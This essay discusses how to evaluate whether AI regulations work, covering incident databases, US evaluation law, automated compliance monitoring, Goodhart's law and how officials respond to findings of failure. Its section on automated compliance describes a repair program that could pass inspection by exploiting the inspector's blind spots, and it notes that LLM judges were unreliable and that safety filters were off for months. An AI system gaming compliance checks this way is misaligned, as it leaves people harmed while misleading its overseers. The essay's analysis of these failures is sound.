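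For AI incidents, the estimate will usually be too low because prominent failures at well-known developers are likely to be on both lists, while less visible failures at small firms are likely to be on neither. Public databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the databases sometimes treat several related events as one, which makes matching difficult. Officials could still use the estimate as a minimum. In California, Cal OES would have to do the matching itself because outsiders cannot see the confidential reports.

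The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used this method to expose a failure in its own reporting scheme. Since 2003 the bureau had collected reports of deaths during arrest, and it meant the count to be complete. In 2009 and 2011 it also searched the web for cases, and the number of killings by police in its records rose to 496 and then 689, from an earlier average of 406 a year. That could have looked like a wave of police violence. Banks, Couzens and Planty, in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, checked by comparing the bureau's records with a separate FBI list:

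| Killings by police, 2003–2009 and 2011 | Number | Share of estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| In the bureau's records | 3,620 | 49% |
| In the FBI's records | 3,385 | 46% |
| In neither | 2,103 | 28% |
| Estimated total | 7,427 | 100% |

The researchers adjusted for the fact that the sources were not fully independent, because some states reported to both through the same channels. Their total is a lower estimate, which assumes that police agencies that reported nothing had no deaths. If those agencies were like the others, the total was 9,937, of which the bureau had recorded 36 per cent. The web searches had improved the records, which contained about 69 per cent of the estimated killings in 2011. The bureau suspended the scheme while it investigated and then began testing a new design.

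Incident counts also need to be adjusted for how much a type of system is used and for delays in recording. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes doing this with methods from disease surveillance. Its model divides incidents by the estimated use of that type of system, estimates how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the records, and uses Google search trends to account for bursts of media attention. These methods work better for common harms than for catastrophes, because there may be no catastrophes to count.

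### Evaluation duties in existing US law

Ho and colleagues argue that US federal law already requires much of this. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, measure results against a baseline and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 makes them list their most important questions and plan studies to answer them. Procurement law lets agencies test what they buy. Ho and colleagues propose using these powers to require performance figures for every federal AI project, continuing quality checks for many, and pilots or randomised trials for the highest-stakes ones.

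Ho and colleagues also compare what different methods can establish. Benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits can describe an AI system, but none measures what difference it makes. They say "pilot testing and RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) can measure causal effects. This overstates what pilots can do, since a pilot without a control group has the same weakness as the Colorado baseline.

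The article is about AI that agencies use themselves, not rules they impose on companies. But the 1993 act defines evaluation as assessing how far federal programmes achieve their objectives, and that definition would cover a federal programme for regulating AI. The act does not bind Cal OES or New York City's consumer department, so states and cities would have to write similar duties into their own laws.

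The federal record suggests that agencies can easily satisfy a general duty to evaluate without learning much. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers. Its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them. The Department of Labor planned 26 evaluations for 2023 and 2024 but only two for 2026. The most specific federal requirements for testing AI are in White House guidance, which any new administration can withdraw. A legislature that wants to know whether an AI rule works should therefore name the rule, the outcome and the date in the law itself.

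### Does continuous monitoring measure outcomes?

Some researchers propose replacing the yearly audit with software that checks AI systems continuously. People may start using a system in ways that nobody tested, so Dussert calls it a "compliance fiction" to treat the system as compliant indefinitely after it passes one audit. She built GOVLLM, an open-source program in which small AI models each score a system's answers from 0 to 1 on criteria drawn from the EU AI Act and other rules. The program combines the scores into a weighted average and stops using any system that falls below a minimum on one of the criteria. If the models' scores differ widely, a person decides.

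This measures compliance more frequently, but it doesn't measure outcomes. The judges read what a system wrote and have no information about what happened to the person who read it. A hiring assistant could give clear explanations, protect applicants' data and score close to 1 every day while the employer kept rejecting as many qualified women as before.

The judges were also unreliable. Dussert tested four on 49 cases with known answers, and they agreed with those answers 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would have matched about half the answers. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. She chose models small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones would probably do better.

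Frequent checks on behaviour can still be very useful. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors for 11 months, and a daily automated check that they were running could have found the gap almost at once. Monitoring would come closer to measuring outcomes if evaluators linked each decision to a later event, such as who got the job or whether a customer reported an injury.

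Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, would automate the repairs too. In their design, an "Inspector" program checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" program alters the system, and the two repeat this until the Inspector finds no violation. Marino and Lane expect this to prevent some harm by fixing violations quickly. They also warn that a wrong finding of compliance would be especially damaging, because the Mechanic would then leave the fault unrepaired. The Mechanic may also, by trying changes until the system passes inspection, find one that exploits a blind spot in the Inspector and leaves the system just as harmful.

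### Gaming, speed, secrecy and cost

That danger is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. Even outcome measures are vulnerable. Suppose 300 women apply to an employer and it hires 30, or 10 per cent. It then advertises where fewer women look, so only 200 women apply, and it hires 28. The hiring rate for women has risen to 14 per cent, although the employer has hired fewer women.

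Ho and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agencies under the 1993 act also learned to set goals they could be sure of meeting. In one budget document, the Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo was "over target" on every measure. The measures included the system's uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of the drugs seized, but not how often the system flagged harmless people.

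Goodhart's law is a good reason not to attach large rewards or penalties to a single number, but outcomes are still worth measuring. In the hiring example, an evaluator who also tracked the number of women hired would have noticed the trick. Employers also find it harder to prepare for test applications, because they do not know which ones are tests. And if a city uses the figures to judge its rule rather than to rank employers, employers have less to gain from distorting the figures. The city's officials would still want good results, so somebody else should do the evaluation.

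Speed is a more serious problem for frontier AI. In the biology trial with novices, newer models had overtaken the ones being tested before the trial ended. But a rule usually lasts much longer than a model. New York City's hiring law has been in force for more than three years, long enough for several rounds of test applications. Some evaluations can also be quick. Ho and colleagues point out that large technology companies already run randomised experiments on changes as small as the colour of a button. A developer could test a new safeguard this way, by introducing it to randomly chosen accounts first. That would be harder to defend for a safeguard against weapons, because leaving half the accounts without it could be dangerous.

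Companies also object that evaluation would expose their secrets, which is sometimes plainly an excuse. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up whose draft contract forbade a leading law school to conduct any "test or review" of its product. The clause was removed after last-minute negotiations. When the secrets are real, a confidentiality agreement can protect them without giving the company control of the findings, as one did in the pymetrics study. Federal guidance already bars contracts that stop an agency from sharing test results internally, and Ho and colleagues want the government to clarify that internal sharing includes sharing with outside evaluators the agency hires. Evaluators can also use test applications, which require no access to company secrets.

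Small regulators have good reason to worry about the cost of evaluation, since even large ones struggle to pay for it. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A federal commission recommended letting agencies spend a small fraction of each programme's budget on evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Evidence Act. One cheaper option is for agencies to share an evaluation team. The federal Office of Evaluation Sciences, which relied partly on academics on temporary assignment, completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies from 2015 until it closed under the second Trump administration. A state could set up a similar office to serve all its regulators.

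Some of these steps are inexpensive. A regulator can use its existing staff to make test calls, keep the list from which it draws its inspections, and publish its definition of failure. If money is short, it should record the baseline first and pay for the analysis later, because it cannot go back to collect the baseline data.

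## Do officials change course when an evaluation finds failure?

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a city's bias-audit rule has not changed whom employers hire. The rule will improve only if the official in charge learns of the report, believes it and acts on it. If officials completed each step 70 per cent of the time, they would correct only about a third of failing rules. Researchers have tested all three steps, though mostly with social programmes and government letters rather than regulation. Officials seem fairly willing to learn of unwelcome results and, with some exceptions, to believe them, but they are much worse at acting on them.

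### Wanting to know

Political leaders will give something up to find out whether a policy works. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran an experiment with 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. Each official received tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give up some of them to see the results of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

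Officials who saw the results revised their own estimates towards them, and revised them further when the study was large, but about a quarter made no change. They reacted about as strongly to bad news as to good. This conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's finding that people in and around government give more weight to good news, although Hjort and colleagues' test was imprecise. The mayors were also reading about programmes in other places, so none of them had to accept that a policy of their own had failed.

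### Bad news about a familiar policy

Many US states offer small cash deposits to people who open a college savings account. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, ran the first experimental test of these incentives with the Illinois state treasurer's office. They emailed 150,000 residents, randomly offering them nothing, $10, $50 or $100 to open an account. Over four weeks, 21 people opened one: none of those offered nothing, one offered $10, 11 offered $50 and nine offered $100. The gap between 11 and none is probably not due to chance, so the larger sums may have had some effect, but it amounted to about three accounts per 10,000 emails.

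Briscese and List then surveyed people who work on such programmes. They invited about 1,200 people registered for a national conference of state treasurers' staff in May 2024, and 143 answered. The respondents first guessed the results of a pilot with 7,500 emails. On average they expected 5 per cent of the 1,875 people offered no money, or about 94, to open an account, but only one did.

The researchers showed half of the respondents the pilot results and asked everyone to predict the full trial's results, with a chance of a gift card for accurate answers. Officials who had not seen the pilot results expected the best incentive to raise sign-ups by 19.5 percentage points, while those who had seen them expected about 1 point.

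The officials had almost completely changed their minds about the trial, but it is less clear that they did so about the policy. The researchers later asked how well such incentives work in each official's own state. Officials who had seen the results were somewhat more likely to call the incentives ineffective, but the difference was at best marginally significant. Officials whose own organisations used the incentives were less likely than others to call them ineffective. They may have known of better evidence, or they may have been defending their own work, as people who make rules tend to do.

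Briscese and List also report that the disappointing results reduced officials' demand for further experiments. Respondents who had seen the results rated their interest in a meeting about joint research at 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent among those who had not. Of those who had seen the results, 4 per cent clicked on a link to introductory material about trials, compared with 11 per cent of the others. In its summary of the study, the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute concludes that officials came to question "even the scientific approach in general".

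The data do not support such a strong conclusion. Each group had about 70 people, of whom perhaps three clicked in one group and eight in the other. The reported probability of seeing such a gap in interest by chance was 9 per cent, and the averages and spreads that the researchers published later imply about 15 per cent on a conventional two-sided test. They also did not register their analysis of this survey in advance, which they called an oversight. When the officials divided a hypothetical $100,000, those who had seen the results gave 31 per cent to trials of new ideas, compared with 21 per cent among the others. They gave less to a larger trial of the incentives.

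If demand for experiments did fall, officials may have feared the public's reaction. In a parallel survey of 1,200 Americans, people who read the trial's disappointing results still supported policy experiments, but they saw the agency behind the trial as less competent and, less certainly, less honest. A short explanation of why the trial was worth running repaired much of the damage to the agency's reputation for competence, but not for honesty.

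Officials may instead have doubted the study, or concluded from one failure that trials are not worth the trouble. Briscese and List (2026) planned a second survey to distinguish these possibilities. Some officials would see the results of another failed policy, and others would see the same results with an explanation of why the study was reliable. If the explanation restored interest in experiments, doubt about the study had probably caused the loss of interest.

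Other researchers have found people harder to persuade. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners predicted a trial's results. Forecasters who learned that a pilot had found no effect were as optimistic as the rest, and people who considered themselves experts in the field were especially resistant. Briscese and List showed their respondents the exact number of accounts opened in each group, which was perhaps harder to dismiss.

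### Which evidence officials find convincing

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Each official read either strong or weak evidence about two of four policies: focused deterrence (a crime-reduction strategy), "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws, cash assistance and rent control. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence from single small studies or anecdotes. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

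This is encouraging, because the officials were politicians and some of the policies were divisive. But the strong evidence increased support in all four cases, so we can infer little from the experiment about how officials respond when they learn that a policy has failed.

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab, had a less encouraging result. It surveyed 1,713 local government employees, few of them elected. Each person compared pairs of invented programmes in 15-row tables of randomly varied details and said which, if either, they would recommend. Programmes with a large effect were 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than those with no effect. Favourable politics, such as a supportive council, raised the chance of a recommendation by 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics.

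The quality of the evidence had little effect on recommendations. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group raised the probability of a recommendation by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 raised it by 3.2 points. Respondents also judged the evidence more reliable when the effect was large, with everything else unchanged. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited took part, and 72 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, so the exact figures may not hold for local government as a whole.

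The two experiments may disagree because the officials in Bergan and colleagues' experiment read a few sentences about the research, while the People Lab's respondents had to spot the method among 14 other details. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) supports this explanation. Education officials changed their beliefs substantially and lastingly only if they had read a brief, plain account of how the researchers produced the result. Even so, six weeks later the average official gave the research only about 20 per cent of the weight and their own earlier view the rest.

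An evaluator who finds that a bias-audit rule has no effect can therefore expect officials to take the finding seriously. But the agency may also have a comparison of hiring before and after the rule that makes the rule look effective, and officials may trust it just as much. The evaluator needs to explain in plain words why the comparison is misleading.

Whether officials act on evidence also depends on who presents it. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, had think tanks, newspapers and a research institution tell local policymakers about the same low-cost, uncontroversial policy. Adoption was 65 per cent higher when the organisation shared the policymaker's ideology. If only an industry association reports that an AI rule is failing, many of the officials who support the rule will probably ignore the report.

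### From belief to action

Evidence sometimes changes what governments do. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a mayor's municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32 per cent. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised that chance by about 4 points. The letters are cheap and bring in money, so sending them is among the easiest changes a government could make.

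Cities often fail to use the results of their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team specialises in "nudges", small changes such as simpler wording in a letter about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped to design the changes, which cost little. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested change in 27 per cent of cases.

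| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the change |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| City's contact person had left | 19% |
| City's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| Letter or email was new | 12% |
| City already sent the letter or email | 67% |

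Cities were about as likely to adopt a change whether or not it had worked. They adopted 38 per cent of the changes with effects in the top third and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but this gap could be due to chance. The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Academics and nudge specialists had expected adoption to be about 11 percentage points higher in those cases, but it was 55 points higher.

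DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, while one that created a letter for the trial has to find somebody to keep sending it. When cities did not adopt a new letter, they usually sent nothing. The gap between existing and new letters also appeared among trials within a single city, so it did not arise just because some cities are better run. City employees said the most helpful change would be for decision-makers to make adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful. As a result, the cities gained about a third of the improvement their own trials had shown was possible.

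These cities were deciding whether to adopt something new, whereas a regulator with a failing rule has to repair or abandon something it already runs. Inertia probably makes the rule harder to abandon, because it already has staff, forms and a budget. Small repairs should be easier. A city could easily add a question about final hiring decisions to its audit template, but to introduce random inspections it would have to recruit inspectors and give them a new routine.

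### Review dates and public replies

A law can require officials to check by a set date whether a rule works. Under a British act of 2015, ministers who make detailed rules for business must include a review clause or explain why they have not, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's evidence on regulation (RPC, 2025). Departments should normally finish the first review within five years, then review the rules again every five years.

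Departments often miss the deadlines for their post-implementation reviews. In 2021 they were completing only 40 per cent on time. In April 2025, when 85 reviews were overdue, RPC published a league table of the departments furthest behind, together with promises to catch up from the civil servants who ran them. By July the Department for Transport had finished 26 of its 36 overdue reviews, according to RPC's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The total overdue across departments fell to 47 by December but was still 47 the following May, partly because other reviews had become overdue, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026).

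Publishing the backlog and getting departments to reply seems to have helped, at least for a few months. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and another British case shows how that can mislead. In March 2023 an environmental watchdog criticised the government for failing to publish at least 80 reviews. The environment department, Defra, published one review in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Paul Kissack, Permanent Secretary, DEFRA* (2026). The criticism may not have caused the increase, because the watchdog understood that Defra already had plans to clear the backlog, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.

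Officials can complete a review without acting on its findings. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee complains in *From review to reform* (2026) that reviews too often find a regulation working less well than it should "and yet nothing changes". Its league table counts overdue reviews but not the rules that departments changed after a review. The EU must evaluate its AI Act by August 2029, but the British record suggests that this deadline guarantees neither a punctual evaluation nor a response to it.

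Legislators could therefore let an outside auditor publish without the agency's permission, and require the head of the agency to answer each finding by a fixed date, stating what the agency will change or why it will change nothing. This might solve the problem that staff in US cities identified, because a leader who has to sign a public reply has a reason to make the finding a priority. None of the experiments described here tested such a duty. An agency could still refuse in its reply, as New York City's consumer department did when it rejected its auditors' most important recommendations on the hiring law, but the refusal would be public and the council could ask about it.

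### Rules that lapse

Some laws expire unless the legislature renews them, so inaction ends the rule instead of preserving it. The British figures cover reviews, and the US trials covered letters and emails, so neither is evidence of whether expiry leads to better rules.

Letting rules expire unless legislators renew them can remove useful rules along with useless ones. Suppose a country has 100 rules, of which 60 work and 40 do not, and legislators act on 30 per cent of evaluations. If the rules are permanent, legislators repeal 12 of the useless ones and the other 28 stay in force. If the rules expire unless renewed, all 40 useless ones disappear, but legislators renew only 18 of the 60 that work. Real legislatures would probably renew popular rules more readily than this, but expiry still seems better suited to a paperwork duty than to a safeguard whose loss could kill people.

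### When a weak result becomes a case for repeal

Consumer and safety groups have reason to worry that an industry opposed to a rule can treat any disappointing study as proof that the rule has failed. Fixed review dates give it regular opportunities to do so. The British government already links its reviews to deregulation. RPC's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) presents them partly as a way to help cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25 per cent. A department with that target has more reason to look for costs than for benefits. Companies can do something similar with their own policies. Anthropic had good grounds for calling its capability thresholds ambiguous, but it dropped its promise to pause in the same revision.

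Disappointing results are also normal. The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* recounts a later review of ten randomised trials of large US federal programmes, which found weak or no positive effects in nine. Rossi noted that agencies might be carrying out good programmes badly. Linos cites estimates that 50 to 90 per cent of programmes with good evidence behind them have smaller effects once governments expand them. If a government repealed every rule after one weak result, it might have few rules left, and might have repealed some that it only needed to carry out better.

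How far a result of "no effect" should lower confidence in a rule depends on the study's power, which is the chance that it would detect a real effect. If *π* is the probability that the rule works, judged before the study, then afterwards it is

*π* × (1 − power) ÷ [*π* × (1 − power) + (1 − *π*) × 0.95]

The 0.95 is the chance that a study of a useless rule correctly finds no effect. In Briscese and List's table, someone who was 80 per cent sure that a rule worked should be 46 per cent sure after a study with a power of 0.8 finds no effect, and about 15 per cent sure after a second study like it agrees. If the power is only 0.2, the first study should lower their confidence only to 77 per cent. It would therefore be wrong for a lobbyist to cite the weaker study as proof of failure, or for an official to ignore two strong ones.

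A legislature can guard against both errors by specifying, in its definition of failure, how precise a study must be. It can also treat repeal as one of several responses. If bias audits fail because they examine only the software, the city could extend them to final hiring decisions and keep the protection for applicants.

Catastrophes are so rare that most studies of rules meant to prevent them have little statistical power. Nearly all of these rules would lapse if renewal required proof that they work. Officials can still test the parts of a rule and replace those that fail.
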